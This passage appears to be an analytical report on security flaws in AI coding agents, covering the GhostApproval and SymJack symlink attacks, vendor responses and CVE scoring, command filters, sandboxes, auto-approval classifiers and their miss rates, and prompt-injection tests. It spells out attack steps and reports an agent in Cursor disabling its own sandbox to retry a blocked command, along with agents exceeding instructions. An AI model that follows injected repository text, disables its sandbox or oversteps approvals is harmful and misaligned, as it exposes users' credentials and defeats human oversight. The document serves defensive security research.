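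Approval prompts appear later than trust dialogs and each concerns one action, so they should be easier to answer than a question about a whole folder. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that several of these prompts named the wrong file. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes tests of six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf.

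The attack uses a symbolic link, a file that contains only the location of another file. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the other file instead. Developers use links for ordinary purposes, such as sharing one configuration file between several folders. Git stores links like other files, and cloning a repository on macOS or Linux recreates them.

The main version of the attack has four steps.

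1. The attacker publishes a repository containing a link with the name of an ordinary project settings file. The link points to a file in the victim's home directory that lists which keys can log in to her computer over SSH, a protocol for remote access.
2. The README tells the reader to add a certain line to the settings file. The line is the attacker's own key.
3. The developer asks her agent to set up the project, and the model requests the edit.
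4. The harness asks her to approve an edit to the settings file. She agrees, and the operating system writes the key to the login file.

The attacker can then log in without a password if the computer accepts SSH connections and he can reach it over the network. The Hacker News notes that a second version doesn't need SSH. That version writes the attacker's command to a file that the user's shell runs whenever she opens a terminal.

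In Claude Code, the model identified the file in its reasoning as a symbolic link to a Claude settings file, but the prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The prompt omitted this information because the harness writes it from the path in the tool call, without using the model's reasoning. Wiz also quotes a sentence in which the model recognizes a shell configuration file, but attributes it to both Claude Code and Augment, so it is unclear which product produced it.

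Getting the model to follow the README is a steering problem, but showing the wrong file name in the approval prompt is a harness flaw. A patch can correct it by working out the real destination before asking the user for approval.

### Tools that wrote before asking

Three of the products wrote the change to disk without asking the user first, so showing the right name would not have been enough. Windsurf displayed Accept and Reject buttons after saving the change, Amazon Q offered an Undo button after writing it, and Augment showed the user nothing before or after the write.

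An undo button offers little protection here, because an added login key works as soon as it is in the file. Removing the key later doesn't help if the attacker has already used it, and a user who believes she changed a harmless project setting has no reason to remove it.

Augment also followed links when reading. Wiz placed a link in a project that pointed to a file of fake cloud credentials elsewhere on the disk, then asked the agent about keys in the project. The agent read the file without asking for approval and displayed its contents in the chat. Nothing left the computer in this test, but the credentials were in the model's context, where another hostile instruction could have used them.

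### How the six vendors responded

Wiz reported its findings between February 12 and March 5, 2026, and published them on July 8. The table shows each vendor's position at publication, apart from the later changes to Claude Code described below.

| Vendor and product | What the user saw | CVE | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0, on May 27 |
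| Google, Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | Google was considering one | May 22 |
| Cursor | A preview of the edit that named the link | CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0 |
| Augment | Nothing | None | None; the company had acknowledged the report |
| Cognition, Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | None | None; the company had acknowledged the report |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | None | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions warn about links |

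Wiz praises AWS, Google and Cursor for fixing the problem promptly, although its timeline shows that each took 83 to 98 days. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists no workaround for people who can't update. Most users automatically receive the new language server, the background program that supports Amazon Q's editor plugins. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

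The official record of Cursor's flaw describes a different fault from the one Wiz demonstrated. In Wiz's test, the user accepted an edit whose preview named the wrong file. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), Cursor tried to find the real destination before each write. If it couldn't, it used the original path and wrote without asking for approval. An attacker could cause this by pointing a symbolic link at a file that did not exist yet.

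Cursor's advisory credits two research teams, Wiz and Cato AI Labs, according to The Hacker News, so the record may describe Cato's discovery or combine both teams' findings.

The difference affects the severity scores. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the Amazon Q flaw at 8.5 under CVSS 4.0, while MITRE lists the Cursor flaw at 9.3. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* attributes the 9.3 to GitHub and gives no score of its own. The two flaws are rated the same except that the Amazon Q attack is rated as local and needing passive interaction, while the Cursor attack is rated as coming over a network and needing none. If GitHub had used AWS's ratings for these two measures, the Cursor flaw would also have scored 8.5 and been rated high instead of critical. Rating the interaction as "none" makes sense if Cursor never asked for approval, but according to the record, the user also has to give the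 agent a harmless request, as in the calendar attack.

### The same trick with a copied file

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), published six weeks earlier, describes a closely related attack. The agent follows instructions from a file in a hostile repository to copy what appears to be a video into a documentation folder. The "video" is a settings file, and the destination is a link to the agent's configuration. When the user approves the copy, the operating system overwrites the configuration. The next time the agent starts, it launches a new MCP server that runs the attacker's program.

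The attack used a shell command because the agents' file-writing tools warned about sensitive files. The approval prompt for the shell command showed its text, which mentioned only videos. Adversa AI got the attack to work in Claude Code, Cursor's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini and Antigravity command-line tools.

Unlike TrustFall, SymJack doesn't need hostile settings to be present when the user answers the trust dialog. The repository's configuration files start out empty, so a developer who checks them first will find nothing wrong. Anyone who lists the folder's files in detail can see the link and the instruction file, although Adversa AI hid the instruction in that file among about 19,000 nearly blank lines.

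The vendors were less receptive to this report than they had been to Wiz's. Google declined it, saying that users who clone a hostile repository and approve the command are in effect attacking themselves. OpenAI's bug bounty program called the attack theoretical and pointed out that the user approves the copy. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links. GitHub and xAI had not replied by the end of May.

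Google had fixed Antigravity's approval prompt four days before Adversa AI published its findings. Google therefore treated a misleading prompt as a flaw in one product and as the user's responsibility in others. It may have treated them differently because one attack used the agent's file-writing tool and the other used a shell command. In both cases, the user agreed to change one file and the agent changed another.

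Anthropic also rejected the report. Its bug bounty rules exclude links and command aliases that bypass permission prompts. Adversa AI thinks that exclusion was meant for shortcuts developers set up on their own machines, not links that a stranger puts in a repository. Claude Code changed soon afterward anyway. When the link led to the agent's configuration, the researchers saw a warning in version 2.1.129 that they had not seen in version 2.1.128.

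Adversa AI accurately describes version 2.1.129 as a partial patch. It also writes that this version "shows the real destination path", but in its own comparison, the warning still named the link when the link led to the project's MCP configuration. When the link led to a private SSH key, the main warning was missing, and the folder's name appeared only in the option to allow access permanently.

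### When Claude Code began to warn

Wiz sent its report to Anthropic on February 14, 2026. The report lists Claude Code 2.1.42, released the day before, as affected. Shortly before publishing, Wiz found that from version 2.1.173 onward, Claude Code resolved links and warned before writing to sensitive files. Wiz asked whether its report had led to the change, and Anthropic declined to comment.

On July 7, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped the warning in the dialog for edits and writes after an internal review, in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report. It said its earlier refusal to comment was an automatic reply.

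If version 2.1.42 showed the prompt in Wiz's screenshots, the two accounts can't both be right. Anthropic's release notes for versions 2.1.32 through 2.1.42 don't mention a warning about links, but this is weak evidence because release notes often leave out small changes. Anthropic's first reply to Wiz, on February 15, is stronger evidence. As Wiz quotes it, Anthropic argued that the user was responsible and didn't say that the product already warned her, which would have been the simplest answer. But the person handling the report may not have known about the warning.

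Both accounts could be accurate. Wiz began its research on February 10 and may have taken some screenshots with an older version. The warning may also have existed but not appeared for this kind of link. In version 2.1.49, released on February 19, Anthropic improved some prompts about restricted paths that had given "a bare prompt with no context". Testing versions 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 with Wiz's test repository could settle the question.

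SymJack shows that whatever Anthropic shipped in February did not cover copies made from the shell. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic's claim about the dialog for edits is true, because the attack used a shell command.

Anthropic has since added more protection. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* that Claude Code now asks before writing to shell startup files, the target in the second version of GhostApproval. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file tools refuse any path outside the working folders, even in modes that don't ask for approval. In November, it extended the checks on copy and move commands to commands that give the program's full path.

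### What trusting a folder can cover

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario fell outside the threat model because the user had confirmed that she trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. It gave LayerX much the same answer about the calendar attack. On TrustFall, it held that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's whole configuration.

There is a good case for this position. Most people who clone a project are about to run its tests or install its dependencies, and either step lets the project's author run code with the user's privileges. Preventing an MCP server from starting does little to protect someone who will soon run the author's build script. The harness also has no reliable way to judge whether the author should be trusted. Setting the boundary at the dialog gives researchers and the vendor a clear test, since anything that runs before the user accepts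 is a flaw. Utevsky doesn't dispute where Anthropic has set that boundary.

Wiz and Adversa AI reply that consent requires accurate information. Wiz argues that if the prompt names a harmless file but the write goes to a login file, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Utevsky similarly thinks a reasonable user who sees the trust dialog takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code in it, and doesn't expect programs to start silently with access to everything else.

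These arguments apply to the cases in different ways.

| Case | What the user agreed to | What happened | Does trust in the folder cover it? | Did the question mislead her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustFall | Trusting a project | The project's servers started | Arguably, since the servers are part of the project | By omission |
| GhostApproval in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity | Editing a named project file | A file outside the project changed | No | Yes, the name was wrong |
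| SymJack | Copying a video | The agent's configuration changed | Only if that configuration is in the project | Yes, the destination was wrong |
| GhostApproval in Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment | Nothing before the write | A file outside the project changed | No | There was no question to answer |

Anthropic's position is weakest on GhostApproval, partly because of how Claude Code works. In Manual mode, its file tools need the user's approval before leaving the working folder, so the trust dialog alone doesn't authorize such a write, and Anthropic has to rely on the later approval. But the prompt named the wrong file, so the user approved a write to that file instead. She could have found the link by inspecting the repository, but a prompt is of little use if she has to investigate every file name in it.

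Anthropic does treat symbolic links as a security problem when nobody has approved the action. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* describes a flaw, fixed in version 1.0.120, in which Claude Code's deny rules failed to account for links. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* reproduces an advisory about a link that let Claude Code write outside the workspace despite its sandbox. Anthropic also fixed a flaw that let links escape the working folder in a mode that accepts edits automatically. In its view, then, an action the user has approved is the user's own decision rather than a flaw, so the accuracy of the prompt matters a great deal.

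TrustFall is harder to judge. The servers belong to the project, the new dialog mentions executing files, and Anthropic never promised that a trusted project would stay inside its folder. But the old dialog mentioned MCP servers and let users decline them, and Gemini CLI lists them in its dialog. The new dialog can be worse than the old one even if Anthropic is right that this isn't a vulnerability.

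Other vendors define consent differently. AWS issued CVE-2026-12957 because Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a project's configuration, even though the user first had to trust the workspace. Cursor ran hooks from a project's Claude Code settings file without separate approval. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) lists that behavior as CVE-2026-48124, with a score of 8.5. These decisions don't prove Anthropic wrong, since each vendor defines its own threat model. But CVE counts are a poor way to compare the products, because a vendor that defines consent broadly will publish fewer CVEs.

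The Hacker News reports a real attack in which a worm called Miasma put agent configuration files in a Microsoft Azure repository so that its code would run when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. Developers had some reason to trust a project from Microsoft, but trusting its author would not have protected them.

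### Accurate prompts and tired users

An accurate prompt helps only if the user reads it. Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Utevsky writes that developers click through generic trust dialogs dozens of times a week, but he gives no data. Neither he nor Wiz tested how developers respond to the prompts they criticize.

Vendors act as if prompt fatigue is a real problem. Anthropic's security page lists "prompt fatigue mitigation" among Claude Code's protections, which lets users approve common safe commands in advance, but the page doesn't estimate how often people approve without reading. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it called the feature a middle ground between approving every file write and skipping permissions altogether. GitHub likewise gave tedium as its reason for letting some of Copilot's tools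 run without asking. This indirect evidence shows that frequent prompts annoy people enough for vendors to redesign their products, but not how many harmful requests people approve as a result.

In GhostApproval and SymJack, the prompt for a malicious link looked the same as the prompt for a normal file. The attacks didn't depend on fatigue, since a developer who read every word would still have approved the change.

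Utevsky proposes a separate dialog for MCP servers, with refusal selected by default, and a one-time approval for each new server. A project with five servers could then trigger six prompts after the trust dialog, and a user in a hurry might accept them all. Listing the servers in the existing trust dialog would add no prompts. A red warning that appears only when a project tries to approve its own servers would be rare enough for users to notice.

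Correcting the file name in an approval prompt doesn't add prompts, so it doesn't add to user fatigue. Requiring approval for every write in Windsurf, Amazon Q or Augment would interrupt users more often. Requiring it only for files outside the project should add few prompts, because those writes should be uncommon in ordinary work, and a user who has seen few such prompts is more likely to read the next one.

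In auto mode, the classifier that decides in the user's place also needs to know where a write will really land.

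## Automatic approval, command filters and sandboxes

Vendors have three ways to make a coding agent depend less on its user's attention. A command filter compares each command with a list and lets matching commands run without a prompt. A sandbox lets a command run but limits the files and network addresses it can reach. With automatic approval, a second model decides whether a command can run. Products combine these controls, and how much the second model has to catch depends on what the filter lets through and what the sandbox would contain.

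### Filters that match a command's text

An agent uses the terminal constantly to search code, build the project and run its tests. The harness keeps a list of commands it runs automatically, so the user doesn't have to approve every command. The vendor supplies a default list, and users can usually add to it.

The filter checks a line of text, which the shell, the program that runs typed commands, then interprets by the rules of its own programming language. One line can hold several commands, and a command can be nested inside another command's argument, where the shell runs it to work out the argument's value. A filter that checks only how the line begins therefore approves anything that follows an allowed command. Splitting the line at the usual separators avoids that mistake but can still miss nested commands. To be reliable, the filter would have to interpret every line exactly as the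 shell does, for every shell the product supports.

Gemini CLI's filter on Windows was more thorough than most text matching. It used the parser for PowerShell, one of the Windows shells, to split each line into grammatical parts and checked every part labeled as a command against the list. However, a bug made Gemini CLI start an older Windows shell every time, and for that shell it only checked how the line began. After a first fix, researchers found that the filter still missed other PowerShell constructs that can start programs. The parser correctly didn't label these constructs as commands, so the filter didn't check them against the list.

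Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presented this case as part of a survey of coding agents in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference. They reported 26 command-injection flaws in 16 products. These flaws let a line pass a filter and then run something other than what the filter had approved. They also counted flaws in sandboxes and in the rules that protect files.

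| Kind of flaw | Reports | Products | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Access to protected files | 43 | 15 | 9 |
| Sandbox escape | 13 | 5 | 1 |

The researchers' own totals, at least 81 reports and 18 CVEs, each differ by one from the sums of these rows.

Five of the seven command-injection CVEs were only reserved, meaning that the flaw had a number but no public record yet. The other two were for Claude Code. Kiro had no CVEs, although it had four reports, as many as Claude Code. Report counts can't be used to rank the products either, because they depend on how long the researchers spent on each one. But the researchers found the same kinds of mistake in products from many companies, which suggests that the method is at fault more than any one team's programming.

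File rules have a similar weakness. An operating system may accept several spellings of the same file path, so a rule that protects only one spelling misses the others. Claude Code also let some commands for moving and copying files bypass its restrictions on direct edits, a weakness that SymJack exploited.

Users weaken command filters by adding their own approval rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in the terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows one allows almost anything. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of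 its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

### What file and network limits prevent

A sandbox works without parsing the command. The operating system checks each action when a process attempts it, so a nested command that gets past the filter still faces the same limits.

According to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, agents on Linux usually run commands in a separate view of the file system, where everything outside the project is read-only. On macOS, they use Seatbelt, which has the kernel check file operations against a policy that the product supplies. The sample policy in *Bad Vibes* permits everything by default and then forbids writing outside a few folders. Such a policy is more convenient than one that starts by forbidding everything, but it allows any dangerous operation its author forgot to forbid.

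| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No writing outside the project | Adding a login key or a startup command, as in GhostApproval | Changing project files that another program will use |
| No reading of private files outside the project | Copying login keys and cloud credentials | Copying the project's own code and secrets |
| No network access, or only approved addresses | Sending stolen data out, or downloading another program | Damaging files the process can write, or leaking data through an approved address |

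File limits and network limits depend on each other. A process that can read a cloud credential and contact any server can steal the credential without writing anything. If the network is blocked but the process can write to a startup file, it can add a command that can later run outside the sandbox with network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex has network access off by default and that the operating system typically confines the agent to the current workspace.

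In the products that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman studied, the sandbox applied only to the tool that runs commands. The tools for reading and writing files ran outside it, and commands on the approved list usually did too. A flaw in the filter could therefore also let a command run outside the sandbox. The researchers also found that most agents made the mistake described in the official record of Cursor's symbolic-link flaw. When the harness couldn't work out a file's real destination, it fell back on the path it had been given.

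The project folder is a harder problem, because an agent that can't write there is of little use for programming. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (July 2026) showed that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files the agent has written inside it. The three work for Pillar, which sells a product that monitors such handoffs. They list fixes for their findings in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Google judged the two findings in Antigravity difficult to exploit and downgraded them. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google reasoned that an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. The second condition is common in ordinary development work.

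Sandboxes also take effort to maintain. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring access to the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. Without automatic approval, a person would have had to answer a prompt for each one.

### How automatic approval works in Claude Code

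According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness immediately runs read-only tools, edits to files inside the project, and actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules. It sends all other actions to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file writes outside the project. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program, such as those for interpreters, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

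Anthropic exempts edits to project files because users can review them through version control. But that review would come too late for edits to settings files like those in the attacks on Copilot and Kiro.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, so hostile text in a web page never reaches the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's own comments, since a misled agent might write a persuasive justification for its actions. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier receives only the call that would send passwords to a site the user never mentioned, which is enough to justify blocking it.

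The drawback is that the classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it can't distinguish details the agent looked up from ones the agent made up. Anthropic's example is a job number that the user never gave. The classifier also misses symbolic links when only a folder listing shows that a settings file is really a link to somewhere else. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

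The decision has two stages. A fast check answers yes or no with a single token and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step. More than twenty default rules define what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security settings, running code from outside repositories and skipping review on shared systems. The user can authorize an action, but only in words that specifically cover it, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

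By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, and it lets the agent install packages that the repository already lists. These defaults are sensible for a developer's own project, but if the developer has just cloned someone else's library, a stranger wrote both the trusted code and the package list.

A separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it detects text that looks like an injected instruction, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. To succeed, an attacker has to mislead the agent despite the warning and then get it to request an action that the classifier will approve.

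### How Codex's reviewer differs

Codex keeps its sandbox on, and actions that the sandbox permits run without review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. When the agent requests an action outside those limits, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. This reviewer can approve low-risk actions and, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

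| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Most actions other than reading and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or the user's other limits |
| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Agent's visible comments | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| Further checks of its own | None described | Read-only checks, rarely used |
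| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

Codex's reviewer receives tool results, while Anthropic's classifier does not. The results let the reviewer check where a job number came from, but they can also contain an attacker's text. Neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this choice on prompt injection. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the tool results and the agent's comments, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overeager actions, where an agent exceeds its instructions while trying to help.

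The companies also differ in how widely they have introduced the feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where a user or administrator had set a different mode. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI released auto-review in April, but its documentation lists the user as the default reviewer, so Codex users have to select auto-review themselves.

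### The published error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The table compares the fast check alone with the complete two-stage process.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast check | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
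| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier allowed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change but had not said that it could overwrite the shared history.

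None of these sets directly measures how the system handles a stranger's instructions. Anthropic tuned the classifier on overeager behavior and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both, and it expects the same rules to block an action regardless of what caused the action.

OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests to leave the sandbox. In artificial tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% covers running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to refuse, and that their own judgment often agreed with the reviewer's.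 This may be right, but the figure still depends heavily on which attacks are counted. The two companies used different test sets, so comparing OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate with the other company's 17% doesn't show which reviewer is better.

Anthropic has since strengthened its classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never been given, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

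### Compared with a person clicking through

Anthropic defends the default by comparing the classifier with users, and its August announcement includes data on approval fatigue that earlier arguments lacked. It hired 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

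The testers worked in a test environment, so a bad command couldn't put their own files or credentials at risk. People may be more careful on their own machines, but they would have to be far more careful to match 89%, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts in practice. The study supports the claim that auto mode recognizes visibly dangerous commands better than a hurried user does. It doesn't show how either performs when a command looks harmless, as an attacker would try to make it look.

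Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier didn't necessarily cause the difference.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

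The August announcement also reports that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode in a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review that could change the result.

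This result doesn't appear in the prompt injection chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The chapter does report a different test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic's own testers ran that test in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, using 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each.

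A clean run doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. At a success rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test | What counts as one independent trial | n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Code | Each attempt | 720 | 0.42% |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Code | Each scenario | 72 | 4.1% |
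| System card, Claude Cowork | Each attempt | 1,290 | 0.23% |
| System card, Claude Cowork | Each scenario | 129 | 2.3% |

Ten attempts at one scenario may be nearly the same test, so it is safer to assume that only the scenarios are independent. The bound is then ten times higher, at 4.1%, and applies to the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would work within ten attempts.

Another test in the system card supports this reading. In 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. With probes on but without the classifier, 0.18% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about 12 scenarios should have had at least one. Only four did, so the successes were concentrated where the attacker had found something that worked.

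The zero is also little evidence that the classifier works. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Nearly every attack failed without auto mode, so there was little left for it to block. The browser test in the system card is better evidence that the safeguards work. Without them, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and with auto mode none did. For the older Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%.

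Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them on the newer ones. The system card's coding test is closer to an adaptive attack, but its attacker also learned on earlier models, and the test didn't include the classifier. Anthropic has therefore not published a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks with all of auto mode on.

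### Attacks that got through, and what the vendors replied

Researchers outside the companies have gotten attacks past automatic approval. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organization, showed that prompt injection could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's program while checking a stranger's code for security flaws. In August, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

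Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and at least nine of the 15 runs succeeded. If the true success rate for his attacks had been 0.42%, the chance of at least one success in 15 runs would have been about 6%. His result doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs test, because he designed his attacks to get past this product and the test's sample didn't include them. He described them as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) calls Rehberger one of the most credible researchers on prompt injection and says Anthropic is putting a lot of faith in auto mode.

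AI Now concludes that agents like these are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that human oversight won't fix the problem because people under time pressure approve too much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes a narrower view from Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI. He agrees that models can't reliably separate text from instructions, but he blames a common setup that gives one process untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems, protected only by a classifier. Mahammadli's explanation fits the evidence better, because the same injected text would do much less damage in a sandbox with no credentials and no network.

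AI Now informed both companies, although its researchers said the finding fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Infosecurity Magazine reports no reply from either. Anthropic did reply to Rehberger, saying the behavior was working as designed. In his paraphrase, it called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee."

OpenAI similarly describes auto-review in its documentation as "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues report cases from their own testing in which the reviewer could be misled, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide such guarantees. Anthropic also says in its August announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

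This is awkward for Anthropic, which had rejected LayerX's and Wiz's reports partly because the user decides which actions to approve. In auto mode, a classifier makes many of those decisions by default, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee the classifier. A user who accepts the defaults has the trust dialog and a best-effort check, but no firm limit on what an approved command can reach unless she turns on the sandbox. Codex's reviewer can make mistakes too, but the sandbox still confines everything the agent hasn't requested to run outside it. Rehberger likewise considers the real boundary for Claude Code to be operating-system isolation combined with control over outgoing network traffic.

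### Browsers built into coding assistants

Several assistants now include a browser so the agent can preview a project or read a web page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports on five of these browsers, which the company Forever Security tested in 2026. In an ordinary browser, a page can't run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser itself writes the address bar. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions for the agent, and in each product one of these three protections failed.

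| Product | Rule that failed | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page can't run commands | Fixed October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Fixed October 13, in version 1.1.29 |
| Claude Desktop | A local file can't read other files | Not listed among the open flaws, but no fix reported |
| Visual Studio Code | A local file can't read other files | Not fixed |
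| Codex | A local file can't read other files | Not fixed |

In the three products with the file-reading flaw, a developer who opened a local page from a hostile project could have login keys and cloud credentials stolen from anywhere on the disk. The developer had little reason to be suspicious, because the assistant had offered the link. The fake address in Copilot could make a false sign-in page look like GitHub's. Browser makers had long ago worked out rules that would have prevented these harness flaws.

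Exploiting Cursor's flaw depended on how the model behaved and didn't work every time. A web page led the agent to request a command, and the user approved it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. A sandbox is supposed to limit the damage when the model makes a bad decision, and it can't do that reliably if the agent can turn it off.

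Cursor fixed its flaw three weeks after Forever reported it but never replied to the researchers, and GitHub fixed Copilot before Forever had filed a report. OpenAI hadn't answered the report it received on July 27. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports they received because the user had trusted the project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, objects that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts the trust dialog and it "provides zero protection to the user." Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on July 23 but accepted as valid one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day.

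## Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a server that automatically tests, reviews or publishes code, usually when something changes in the repository. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a pipeline can start when someone proposes a change (a pull request) or files a bug report (an issue). Some projects now run a coding agent in the pipeline to review pull requests and sort issues. Weizman complained that everyone accepts the trust dialog, but in a pipeline the dialog never appears because nobody is there to answer it.

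### What changes on a server

To reach a developer's machine, an attacker has to get the developer to clone a project or read a page that the attacker controls. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can give the agent input by opening an issue, which may also start the agent automatically.

Nobody can answer an approval prompt in a build pipeline, so someone has to decide in advance which tools the agent may use. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on a talk at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, describes how this works in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub's pipelines. In tag mode, the agent responds when someone mentions Claude in an issue and uses tools Anthropic has already approved. In agent mode, the repository's owner writes the prompt and chooses the tools. Google's equivalent, run-gemini-cli, approves every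 tool call.

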